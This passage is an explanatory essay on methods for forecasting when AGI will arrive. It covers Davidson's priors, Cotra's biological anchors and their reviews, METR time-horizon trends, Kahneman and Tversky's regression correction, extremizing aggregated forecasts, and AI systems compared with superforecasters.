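In a third version, Davidson counted each 1% increase in the most computing power anyone had used to train an AI system as a trial. His central estimate rose to 15%, because computing was getting cheaper and companies were spending much more on it. This version depends on further guesses, including how much the most expensive training run would cost by 2036. Davidson used $100 million as a conservative figure and $100 billion as an aggressive one. By 2025, a comment on *Takeoff speeds update*, a later revision of another of his models, cited an estimate of $400 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, four times Davidson's conservative figure.

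Davidson set the starting weights by intuition, giving 30% to each of the three versions and the remaining 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. The result was about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other choices he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the report, objected that it makes no sense to talk about a "first trial" for AGI, let alone give it a probability. Davidson addressed this kind of objection in the report by testing models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These models gave AGI a much lower probability in the early years, but after a few decades they agreed with his simpler model to within a factor of two. Treating research as a series of yearly trials therefore seems to be a smaller problem than the choice of N.

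### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, Davidson's colleague at Open Philanthropy, had used computing power more directly to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. Transformative AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* roughly summarizes her question as how much it would cost to train an AI model as big as a human brain to do the hardest things people do, and when that will be cheap enough for someone to try.

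Cotra used biology to estimate the computation needed. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists six estimates, or anchors. One is all the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up, and another is all the computation nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved. Three others start from the brain's processing power and ask how much training a neural network of that size would need. These three differ in how long it takes to find out whether a change to the system has helped, since training is slower if the results of an action only show up months later. The sixth is based on the genome.

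These anchors are very far apart, as Davidson's rough values for the first two show. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second for 30 years (about 10^9 seconds) performs 10^24 operations, while evolution took about 10^41. Training GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations, or about a third of the lower figure. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them.

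She then projected how much computation a developer could afford, which depends on the price of computing and on how much companies are willing to spend. She also allowed for algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get the same result from less computation. Multiplying these together gives the growth of effective computation. If it grows at a steady rate, the time until AI is affordable is:

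years = log(required ÷ current) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s. She moved it to about 2040 two years later.

### What the reviews found

By 2026 many forecasters expected AGI much sooner than 2050. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that Cotra's approach was mostly sound and that one bad estimate caused most of the error in her forecast. Companies increased their spending and computing became cheaper at roughly the rates she expected. She also assumed that better methods would make training about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Epoch AI later estimated 3 times. According to Alexander, effective computation has therefore grown 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold.

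*Takeoff speeds update* revises a model that Davidson published in 2023, which built on Cotra's and added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. The update gives different figures, with growth of 2.5-fold a year in the original model and measured growth of about 12-fold. The table shows how long it would take at each rate to close a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, the size Alexander mentions. It assumes steady growth from 2020, which is simpler than any of the real models.

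| Source of the figures | Originally assumed growth | Years needed | Measured growth | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten | 3.6 times a year | 22 | 10.7 times a year | 12 |
| *Takeoff speeds update* | 2.5 times a year | 30 | 12 times a year | 11 |

With the measured rates, both sets of figures give a date in the early 2030s. Most of the change comes from algorithmic progress. In Alexander's version, changing only the algorithmic progress factor from 1.3 to 3 raises the growth to 8.3-fold and cuts the wait from 22 years to 13.

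Cotra had warned that she knew least about this part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a system from 2012 had halved every 16 months, or fallen about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly improve their methods for a task that no AI can do yet. But Alexander says that later research found much faster gains on hard tasks than on easy ones such as image recognition. Her cautious adjustment to the measured trend looked sensible but made the forecast worse.

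*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the anchors were unsound from the start. More than 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor happened in nematodes, which are tiny worms, and it is hard to see what their nervous systems have to do with what it takes to build AGI. Alexander had pointed out that the extreme anchors cancel out, so using only the most plausible one barely changes the date. The reply compares this to an economist whose growth forecast includes the Second Coming at one end and the arrival of generous aliens at the other. Even if the average looked reasonable, we would doubt everything else the economist had written.

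A moderately wrong anchor changes the forecast date only a little. If effective computation grows 3.6-fold a year, a tenfold mistake in the requirement moves the date by less than two years. A mistake in the growth rate matters more because it adds up every year. Averaging the anchors can't help if they are all estimates of the wrong thing. The reply also points out that GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Much of the recent progress came from letting models compute for longer while answering, which Cotra's measure of training left out. Lifland and Kokotajlo likewise thought that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than GPT-4.5's, although they were very unsure.

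Another criticism, from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, is that Cotra's model was too confident because it used single values for quantities such as algorithmic progress. The model gave less than a 10% chance to a date as early as today's typical forecast.

Both reviews treat Cotra's date as wrong, but the 2050s are still far off. The growth rates have been measured, at least roughly, but the requirement of twelve more orders of magnitude has not been tested and would still be a guess even if every growth rate were exactly right. The corrected model's agreement with other current forecasts is only weak support for it, because those forecasters have seen the same systems and many have read the same reports.

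The revised model also depends on a subjective estimate of what current AI can do. *Takeoff speeds update* first put in the new growth rates, which moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. It then estimated that the systems of late 2024 could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and used that to lower the computation needed for full automation from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32. Together the two changes moved the date to late 2028, and some allowance for slowing growth gave a mean of 2030. The post describes the 2.5% as hard to ground in data and gives 1% to 10% as a reasonable range. A lower estimate would produce a later date.

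### Extending the trend in task length

A simpler approach skips computation and extends the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, the time until it reaches a target is:

wait = log₂(target ÷ current horizon) × doubling time

METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024 and about 196 days for the whole series since 2019. In spring 2026, METR put the horizon at a 50% success rate for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 16 hours or more. If it was exactly 16 hours at the end of March, it has to grow tenfold to reach a target of 160 hours, a working month. That takes 3.3 doublings, or 296 days at the faster rate and 651 days at the slower one. The table gives the dates for this target and two others.

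| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (160 hours) | 3.3 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Three working months (480 hours) | 4.9 | June 2027 | November 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | December 2027 | December 2029 |

The choice of doubling time moves the date by one year for the easiest target and two years for the hardest. Neither rate is more objective. Astral Codex Ten links the faster growth since 2024 to models that compute for longer while answering. The recent rate suits someone who thinks this method can still produce large gains. If it gave only a one-off boost, growth should fall back towards the older rate, or below it.

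Nobody knows which time horizon to use as the target, either. Alexander reports that *AI 2027* predicted AI would seriously speed up its own development once it could handle tasks that take a few weeks to a few months, but he adds that the same ability might correspond to quite a different number on METR's graph. The date also depends on the success rate required. At 80%, the Mythos model's horizon was only 3 hours and 6 minutes. If that horizon grows at the same two rates, it reaches a working month in August 2027 or April 2029, seven months later than in the table at the fast rate and fifteen months later at the slow one.

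The starting point is also uncertain, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. People who know this trend well don't rely on it alone to date milestones. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s.

This method is precise, but it does not use a base rate. The relevant base rate would be how long other exponential trends in technology lasted before slowing down. It would be useful, but forecasters would have to make another judgement about which trends to compare.

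### How long hard tests have lasted

Comparing AGI with AI researchers' earlier promises of human-level AI, which failed, suggests that it will come late, while comparing it with the hard tests that researchers write for AI suggests that it will come early. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* observes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best systems score too high for the test to distinguish between them. Scores on MATH and FrontierMath both rose about that quickly.

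These tests are a biased sample of difficult tasks. A benchmark needs answers that someone can score, and its designers usually pick problems that current systems fail but might soon solve, since a test on which every system scored zero for twenty years would not be useful. Companies then train their systems to do well on it, and sometimes the questions leak into the training data. When people recall hard benchmarks that AI systems went on to solve, they also leave out the ones that remain unsolved.

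The record of failed promises is also biased, but in the other direction, because a promise about AGI can fail many times and succeed only once. The two records are compatible, since AI can beat one test after another while AGI stays out of reach, which is more or less what has happened since the first chess programs. They conflict only when a forecaster has to decide whether a new milestone belongs with the tests or with AGI.

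### Three approaches to one milestone

A milestone with a known outcome shows what that decision affects. In September 2025, how likely was it that someone, with or without AI, would prove another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027? The prize's two-year waiting rule doesn't apply to this version of the question.

The case for starting from the record is that it protects us from our impressions. Almost any ambitious project looks more achievable to people who have just seen it make progress, and Davidson's formula at least begins with how long such things have taken. For mathematical conjectures, his figure was a 1/170 chance of a solution each year. Six problems were open for 28 months, or 14 problem-years in total, so the chance of at least one proof was:

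1 − (169/170)^14 ≈ 8%

The case for overriding the historical record is that it predates capable AI mathematicians. By September 2025, AI had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad and its FrontierMath scores were rising fast. A forecaster who took this evidence seriously would have estimated a probability well above 8%. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came fourteen months later.

Details can also mislead forecasters. Simon and Newell used much the same kind of evidence, from their own programs, when they predicted that a computer would soon prove an important new theorem, and they were badly wrong. The forecaster in 2025 had a better reason to depart from the record, because by then many systems had several years of scores on many tests.

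Choosing a different reference class would also have helped. Suppose a forecaster had grouped the Millennium problems with hard benchmarks, which are often solved within two years, and said 50%. Most mathematicians would have thought this silly, because the Clay Institute chose problems that nobody had managed to solve. Yet the proof was about six times as likely under this forecast as under the 8% one (50 ÷ 8). This is some evidence for the benchmark class, but weaker than the ratio suggests, because the example is interesting partly for its surprising outcome. Other milestones that people once thought were close, but that still haven't been reached, would count against that class.

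### Whether "outside view" means anything

Either of those forecasters could have said they were taking the outside view. The phrase originally meant forecasting from a reference class, but Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) complains in *Taboo "Outside View"* that people have since used it for extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to a crowd, correcting for a known bias, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He lists Cotra's model among the things people call the outside view and also among the things they call the inside view.

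Someone who said in September 2025 that a proof was unlikely on "the outside view" might have meant the 8% from past conjectures. They might also have been deferring to the LEAP panel, whose median expert gave 10% for a proof with substantial help from AI, or felt that the idea was far-fetched. Someone extending the trend in test scores could have claimed the outside view for a much higher probability. Only the 8% comes from counting past cases. Kokotajlo worries that the evidence for using reference classes makes the other methods look better supported than they are.

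He is particularly wary of bias correction. A forecaster may say that things usually take longer than people expect, and therefore double the predicted wait. The doubling is a guess, not a lesson from the failed promises of AGI, unless the forecaster has checked how late such predictions usually were. The forecaster has also looked for only one bias, and there may be others in the opposite direction. Cotra's adjustment to algorithmic progress had both weaknesses.

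Kokotajlo recommends that people stop saying "outside view" and name the method they are using. One critic of his essay agreed that people should say what they mean, but thought a ban went too far and had sometimes made conversations worse. Kokotajlo called this milder advice very sensible but stood by his own. Another reader kept the phrase because they thought outside methods were all ways of finding patterns in what has happened, while inside methods were ways of studying the mechanism that will make something happen. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't tell a forecaster which pattern to trust.

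A forecast for AGI can depend heavily on which reference class the forecaster favours. Suppose she takes Davidson's 2.6% chance of AGI in the next ten years from the record of technologies, and a 50% chance, invented for this example, from the record of benchmarks. If she gives the technologies three-quarters of the weight, her combined forecast is about 14%. If she gives the benchmarks three-quarters, it is about 38%. She chooses the weights by judging whether AGI is more like a great invention or more like passing a benchmark.

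## Whether AI forecasts can be corrected

A forecaster can get an average wait from a reference class, but still has to decide how much to trust that average compared with their own impression of the case. In 1977 Kahneman and Tversky proposed a procedure for deciding this. They thought experts' intuitions held a lot of useful information, so they wanted to correct those intuitions rather than discard them. They imagined an analyst who questions an expert and does the arithmetic, though one person can do both jobs.

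### From impression to forecast in five steps

The expert starts by choosing a reference class whose outcomes are known or can be estimated with some confidence. Next, the expert estimates the class average and how widely the outcomes vary, by answering questions such as what share of the books sold more than 15,000 copies. The expert then makes an intuitive estimate from the details of the case, without trying to correct it. After that, the two of them estimate predictability, ρ. Finally, the analyst moves the intuitive estimate towards the class average:

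corrected forecast = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Estimating ρ is the hard part. If the expert has kept a record of past forecasts, the analyst can calculate it. If not, Kahneman and Tversky suggested comparing the task with other kinds of prediction. An editor might feel sure that she predicts book sales better than sportscasters predict winning margins in football, but worse than weather forecasters predict the temperature two days ahead. The analyst could also ask how often she would be right about which of two manuscripts will sell more copies. If she would be right in a proportion p of such pairs, a rough value for ρ is:

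2p − 1

This is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. An editor who expects to get 80% of pairs right has a ρ of about 0.6. If her intuitive estimate is 12,000 copies and books of this type sell 4,000 on average, the corrected forecast is:

4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

She can then accept 8,800, keep her 12,000 or settle on something in between.

Kahneman and Tversky called 2p − 1 a crude approximation, and it can be quite far off. If forecasts and outcomes follow bell curves, getting 80% of pairs right corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81, which would make the corrected forecast about 10,500 copies. But the editor may overestimate how often she would be right, because outcomes seem more predictable in hindsight and people easily remember the times when a strong first impression was correct.

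The formula also assumes that the editor has matched her estimate to her impression. If she has already allowed for uncertainty, the analyst would correct for it twice. To check for this, Kahneman and Tversky compare the share of manuscripts that impressed her more than this one with the share of books that outsell her estimate. If both shares are 5%, the estimate needs the full correction. If 5% of manuscripts impressed her more but 20% of books outsell her estimate, she has already moved it some way towards the average.

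Kahneman and Tversky had some experience with these methods and found them feasible, but they stressed that nobody had systematically evaluated them. They also admitted that long-term forecasts always lack directly relevant data about the reference class, because its outcomes are in the future too. To forecast England's share of the world market in a new kind of urban transport in 2000, for example, they suggested starting with England's present share across many technologies and adjusting for changes in its position in world trade.

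### Correcting a forecast of three years

Suppose an AI expert says that a milestone is three years away. When she compares two milestones of this kind, she correctly predicts which will come first 70% of the time, so ρ is about 0.4. If comparable milestones took eight years on average, her corrected forecast is:

8 + 0.4 × (3 − 8) = 6 years

If they took two years on average, it is:

2 + 0.4 × (3 − 2) = 2.4 years

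The correction doubles her forecast with one class and shortens it by about seven months with the other. A better estimate of ρ would not make the two forecasts agree. With the bell-curve value for 70% of pairs, about 0.59, they become 5.1 and 2.6 years, which are closer together, but one is still about twice the other.

The expert should also say how this milestone compares with the rest of the class. If she thought half of the milestones in the eight-year class looked closer than this one, her impression of it was only average, and matching would have led her to say about eight years. Her three-year forecast must then have come from something else, such as extrapolating a trend, and there is no reason to multiply its distance from the average by 0.4.

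### Working in logarithms

The formula treats the difference between one year and three as equal to the difference between 41 years and 43. For waits, it usually makes more sense to compare ratios, which means doing the same calculation with the logarithms of the years. The result is:

corrected wait = (class average)^(1−ρ) × (intuitive wait)^ρ

Here the class average has to be a geometric mean, found by averaging the logarithms and converting back. With ρ at 0.4, a forecast of three years becomes 5.4 years in a class with a geometric mean of eight, and 2.4 years in one with a geometric mean of two. These results are close to the earlier ones, but the two formulas differ a lot for distant dates. With a class average of eight years, a forecast of 60 years becomes 29 under the ordinary formula and 18 under the logarithmic one.

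Logarithms are even more useful for ranges. Kahneman and Tversky gave a formula for how wide an expert's range should be, compared with the range for the whole class:

width for this case = width for the class × √(1 − ρ²)

When ρ is 0.4, the square root is about 0.92, so everything the expert knows about the case narrows the range by only 8%. Suppose that 90% of the milestones in the eight-year class took between 2 and 32 years. The formula narrows that range from 30 years to 27.5. If we centre the narrower range on the corrected forecast of six years, it begins almost eight years in the past. The same calculation in logarithms gives a sensible range, from about 1.5 to 19 years.

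An expert who says "three years, give or take one" is therefore claiming to know far more than a ρ of 0.4 justifies. Telling her to widen her range probably won't help much. Kahneman and Tversky reported that such advice had done little to reduce overconfidence, because people can't tell how much wider to go. They suggested using a range between the expert's own and the one for the reference class.

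Neither version of the formula can handle milestones that never arrive, because they have no wait to average. An analyst could instead use the median wait, if more than half of the milestones in the class have arrived, or forecast the probability that a milestone will arrive by a fixed year.

### Measuring predictability from past milestones

AI forecasters now have some records to calculate ρ from. *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, checked a dozen of the milestone dates that researchers gave in AI Impacts' 2016 survey. Six were too early and six were too late, and only one outcome contradicted a forecast the researchers had been 90% sure of (they expected AI to have beaten people at the video game Angry Birds). This is good evidence that the dates had no large bias in either direction. It isn't evidence of a high ρ, because someone who gave the same middling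 date for every milestone could also be too early half the time and too late the other half.

To estimate ρ, an analyst could calculate p, the share of milestone pairs that arrived in the predicted order. Twelve milestones make 66 pairs, but the pairs overlap, so they contain much less information than 66 separate tests would. A random ordering would quite often give a value of 2p − 1 at least 0.4 away from zero. We would need many more milestones to tell a moderately good forecaster from a lucky one.

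In 2019, Open Philanthropy commissioned a larger set of 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, with time horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of them had clear answers. An analyst could use records like this to estimate ρ separately for near and distant events, since ρ would probably be lower for distant ones.

Counting pairs also reduces the bias from scoring only the milestones that have arrived, because if one milestone has arrived and another hasn't, we already know which came first. In the earlier invented example, a forecaster expected five milestones in three years and five in ten. After four years, four of the near ones and one of the distant ones had arrived. If we compare near milestones with distant ones using only those arrivals, and leave out ties, she got one pair out of three right. If we also include the milestones that hadn't arrived,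 she got 17 out of 20, close to the 21 out of 24 she would eventually get.

The pairs should all come from the class used for the correction. Almost anyone would expect AI to fold laundry before it can do every human job, and including many pairs that easy would give a high ρ even to someone who can't order similar milestones.

### Todd's forecasts and changes in the process

Adjusting a forecast toward an older trend can make it worse. Todd explains that in early 2025 he could see an older, slower trend and a faster one that had begun in 2024. He couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last or revert to the mean, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the two. Progress stayed on the faster trend, and many of his forecasts were too slow.

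Suppose the length of task that AI can do doubles every six months on the slower trend and every three months on the faster one, close to the two rates METR measured. In eighteen months, the slower trend gives three doublings, or an 8-fold increase, and the faster one gives six, or a 64-fold increase. A forecast halfway between them gives 4.5 doublings, or about a 23-fold increase. If the faster trend continues, that forecast is too low by a factor of almost three.

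Moving a forecast towards a past average works when the new case comes from the same process as the old ones. A student who gets a brilliant exam result will usually do a bit worse next time, because luck probably helped and there is no reason to expect it again. But if AI progress sped up in 2024 for a lasting reason, such as the new models that compute for longer while answering, then the process changed and the old rate was no longer the right average.

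Even so, a forecast halfway between the two trends may have been the best Todd could make at the time. Suppose he thought the trends were equally likely to continue. The halfway forecast would miss by 1.5 doublings either way, for a squared error of 2.25. A forecast on the faster trend would be exactly right half the time and three doublings too high the other half, for an average squared error of 4.5. By this measure, forecasting the faster trend is better only if it has more than a 75% chance of continuing. Todd also says he gave too little weight to the possibility that progress would speed up further, and giving it more weight would have raised his best forecast.

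The method is meant to reduce the average error over many forecasts, so a single miss can't refute it. Todd was wrong about several things, but many of those errors came from the same faster trend, so they aren't independent failures. This case also attracts attention because the faster trend lasted. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters expected much more progress in hydrogen and carbon capture than happened, and moving their forecasts towards a slower past rate would have made them more accurate.

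Todd did not use Kahneman and Tversky's procedure either. He had two trends for one technology and no estimate of ρ. To apply the procedure, he would have had to collect other cases in which a technology suddenly improved faster and find out how often the faster pace lasted.

Some of his error had nothing to do with regression. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated that, when progress is steady on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who expects 12% instead will be too slow even with the right trend. (The rule can't hold at high scores, since 60% can't double.)

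The faster trend may also be a poor guide to what AI can do outside tests. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the length of real internal tasks at OpenAI that AI could do with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's results implied. A forecast between the two trends might still prove accurate for a milestone that depends on real work.

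Forecasters can sometimes allow for a change in the process by adjusting the class average, as Kahneman and Tversky did for England's market share. If the latest milestones in the eight-year class took only about four years, the forecaster can use four as the average, which corrects the expert's three-year forecast to 4 + 0.4 × (3 − 4) = 3.6 years instead of six. The forecaster then has to judge whether waits will stay that short, and a few quick successes may not be enough to tell.

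Kahneman and Tversky expected experts to object that regressive forecasts would almost never predict anything exceptional. They agreed, but replied that a fallible forecaster can correctly predict a few exceptional outcomes only by wrongly predicting many others. Someone who confidently forecast in September 2025 that AI would soon help to solve a Millennium Prize problem seems to have been right, but Simon and Newell were just as bold when they wrongly predicted a computer chess champion within ten years. The early end of the range may matter more than the best guess to someone preparing for AI. In the example, the best guess moved from three years to more than five, but the range still began at a year and a half.

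### Training people to use base rates

The best evidence on training comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, describe four years of trials in which the team randomly assigned forecasters to receive training or not. The training took less than an hour and included lessons on finding comparison classes, averaging independent evidence and recognising common biases. The forecasters then gave probabilities for political and economic events. Trained forecasters had Brier scores 6 to 11% better than untrained ones. (A Brier score is the average squared gap between the probabilities and what happened, so lower is better.)

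This is strong evidence that the training worked, but weaker evidence that base rates were the reason. In the first year, a different training that focused on assumptions and best and worst cases instead of comparison classes helped about as much. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used, and those who ticked comparison classes tended to be more accurate. But the principles weren't assigned at random, so this doesn't show that using comparison classes improved accuracy. For example, forecasts explained with a post-mortem were less accurate, probably because people usually write post-mortems after getting something wrong.

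The improvement is also small compared with the errors in AI forecasts. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to four AI outcomes that all happened. Raising one such forecast to about 14% would have improved its Brier score by 10%. Training might help more with AI than it did with politics, or it might help less, because people who learn to use base rates from decades of slow research could end up further from the truth. The Good Judgment Project's trials didn't test this, because their questions were about world affairs.

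### Taking medians and pushing probabilities outwards

Combining many forecasts is an easy remedy, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that it clearly helped in the 2022 tournament. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) separates the effects of combining forecasts into changes in bias, information and noise.

A simple average mainly removes noise. Suppose 100 forecasters predict a milestone four years too late on average, and their predictions vary around that average with a standard deviation of six years. One forecaster's expected squared error is 4² + 6² = 52. If their deviations from the average are independent, averaging all 100 predictions lowers the expected squared error to 4² + 6²/100, or about 16.4. Adding more forecasters with the same bias would never bring it below 16.

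Some researchers go further and make the combined probability more extreme, which sounds like the opposite of regression. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, used this formula:

new probability = pᵃ ÷ [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

When a is above 1, every probability moves away from 50%.

One of their two reasons is that probabilities can't go below 0 or above 100%. If the evidence supports 90%, a forecaster can be too high by at most ten points but too low by as many as ninety, so random errors tend to pull the average towards 50%. Using the median avoids this problem but not the second one, which is that a forecaster who knows she is missing some of the evidence will sensibly give a less extreme probability, such as 60%. If many people say 60% and each has seen different evidence, someone who had seen all of it could be much more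 confident.

Baron and colleagues tested the formula on 80 questions with two possible answers from the first year of the Good Judgment Project. Forecasters rated their own expertise on each question. The table shows the value of *a* that worked best for each group, and the Brier scores before and after.

| Forecasters | Combined by | Best a | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expert | Mean | 2.43 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
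| More expert | Median | 1.78 | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Less expert | Mean | 3.08 | 0.196 | 0.139 |
| Less expert | Median | 2.34 | 0.184 | 0.153 |

The less expert forecasters' averages needed more extremizing, as we would expect if these forecasters knew they were missing more information. But the researchers chose each value of *a* to fit the same questions they scored, which makes the gains look larger than they would be on new questions. They also left out a question that seemed misleading, on which the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50% and extremizing would have made it worse. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* raises the similar worry that extremizing gives the analyst an extra number to choose. Baron's team has also found cases where the best *a* is below 1, presumably because the original forecasts were too extreme.

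The median expert on the LEAP panel gave AI a 10% chance of helping to solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Setting a to 1.78 changes these to 2%, 8% and 67%. AI seems to have solved one of the problems in 2026, and if that counts despite the prize's waiting rule, the adjustment would have made a bad forecast for 2027 worse. The adjustment also makes the group appear more certain of the date, because it lowers the probabilities for years before the 50% point and raises those for years after it. That could be a serious mistake with AI, where experts disagree so much.

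Pushing a group's forecast outwards can be consistent with regressing each person's forecast. Satopää and Ungar's *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) extends the argument from probabilities to other quantities, which would include years, and argues that a weighted average should move away from the overall mean. For example, two experts might each regress properly and forecast six years for a milestone in a class that averages eight. If ρ is 0.4 for each and their evidence is completely separate, the usual bell-curve assumptions imply a combined forecast of about 4.6 years, because each has an independent reason to expect the milestone early. If both have simply read the same company announcement, the combined forecast stays at six. AI experts have largely seen the same systems and benchmark results, so a group of them probably needs a much smaller push than people with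 separate evidence would.

### Rescaling by past errors

If a forecaster's predicted waits are usually too short or too long by a similar proportion, we can correct the next one by multiplying it. As a rule, Todd takes "six months" from the head of an AI company to mean six to eighteen months, which multiplies the predicted wait by one to three.

An analyst with a proper record of past predictions and outcomes could calculate the multiplier. Suppose a company head predicted waits of 6, 12 and 12 months for three products, which actually took 9, 12 and 30 months. The ratios of actual to predicted waits are 1.5, 1 and 2.5, and their geometric mean is about 1.55. If the same person now promises something in two years, we should expect it in a little over three years.

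This method corrects forecasts that are consistently too early, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's formula corrects dates that are too spread out. It can improve on doubling a forecast out of general suspicion, but only if the record is fair, which requires including promises that are still unmet. A product promised in six months and still missing after two years already has a ratio of at least four. Todd did not draw his rule from such a record. He also wrote it about short waits during eighteen months of unusually fast progress, so there is little reason to apply it to longer forecasts and read "ten years" as ten to thirty.

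For many other forecasters, the multiplier would be less than one. The superforecasters and specialists in the 2022 tournament expected AI to progress more slowly than it did and climate technology to progress faster than it did, so an analyst would need a separate multiplier for each subject. Each multiplier would also have to change as forecasters learn. If they already give earlier dates because their previous ones were too late, the old multiplier will make the corrected dates too early.

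### Frequent feedback

Learning from results may be better than having someone else correct the forecast. Weather forecasters get results every day. In studies that Kahneman and Tversky cite, the next day's temperature fell outside the forecasters' ranges almost exactly as often as it should have.

Forecasters of AI can get some of this feedback by making predictions a few months ahead. Todd says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected both his halfway forecasts and his mistake about logarithmic curves, and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. This is encouraging, but he is judging his own work and may have benefited from a trend that happened to stay steady.

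In the Good Judgment Project, Chang and colleagues found that people who made more forecasts per question tended to be more accurate. They may have learned from the practice or been more careful to begin with. Updating a forecast as news comes in also improves its score without improving the forecaster's initial predictions. People who had taken part in an earlier year did not do significantly better than newcomers.

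### AI systems as forecasters

People tend to skip looking up past cases when they forecast. AI systems can do this much faster than people can, so they might be good at it. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system came from the company Cassi AI.

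Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* describes an earlier version of Cassi's system, which split a question into smaller ones, searched for recent information and combined forecasts from several language models. If the result differed a lot from the price on a prediction market, a language model could review and adjust it. That step improved the Brier score by nearly 0.01. It is a bit like regression toward a class average, with the crowd's forecast in place of the average, but it means that some of the system's accuracy came from people.

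The comparison with superforecasters is indirect, because the Forecasting Research Institute last collected their forecasts in 2024 and had to estimate statistically how they would do on newer questions. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses written before the July result, concluded that earlier claims of parity had not ruled out luck or leaks, in which a system finds the answer in its data. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the test uses only yes-or-no questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the point is correct and matters for milestones, because a system could be good at yes-or-no questions and still be bad at giving dates.

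The evidence looks much worse for AI on dates. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six language models on scientific advances published after the models' training data ended. Each model's predicted dates were too late on average, by 4.9 months for Meta's LLaMA 3.3 to 35.9 months for OpenAI's GPT-4o. For example, GPT-5.4 predicted November 2029 for a finding about opioid drugs that was published in December 2025. When asked separately whether the finding would appear by December 2025, it answered no, partly because the base rate for such a specific result was low.

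That reasoning was sensible, and the late dates may partly come from how Wu's team chose the advances, all of which had happened by March 2026. If advances of a certain kind take five years on average, with the same chance of arriving in any month, a perfect forecaster would give a median wait of about 42 months. But the advances that arrive within the first two years take only about 11 months on average, so the perfect forecaster would look about 30 months too late on a test that included only those. A model that always predicted "a few months from now" would do rather well. LLaMA 3.3 had the smallest error on dates, but it did worst of the six at choosing which method would lead to an advance.

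The yes-or-no questions are a fairer test because they also included altered claims that were false. Wu and colleagues found that all the models did about as well as guessing on them, and always answering no would have been right 57% of the time. Searching for information from before the cutoff helped, but didn't remove the problem. These poor results don't contradict ForecastBench, because the models were answering narrow questions about research, mostly without the searching and combining that Cassi's system does.

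Someone could try to correct the models' forecasts by subtracting their average lateness from each new date. For GPT-5.4, that would move every forecast 9.5 months earlier. But if much of that lateness came from testing only advances that had already happened, the correction would make its forecasts too early. To find the right adjustment, researchers would have to test the models on advances that people proposed before knowing whether they would happen, including those that never did.
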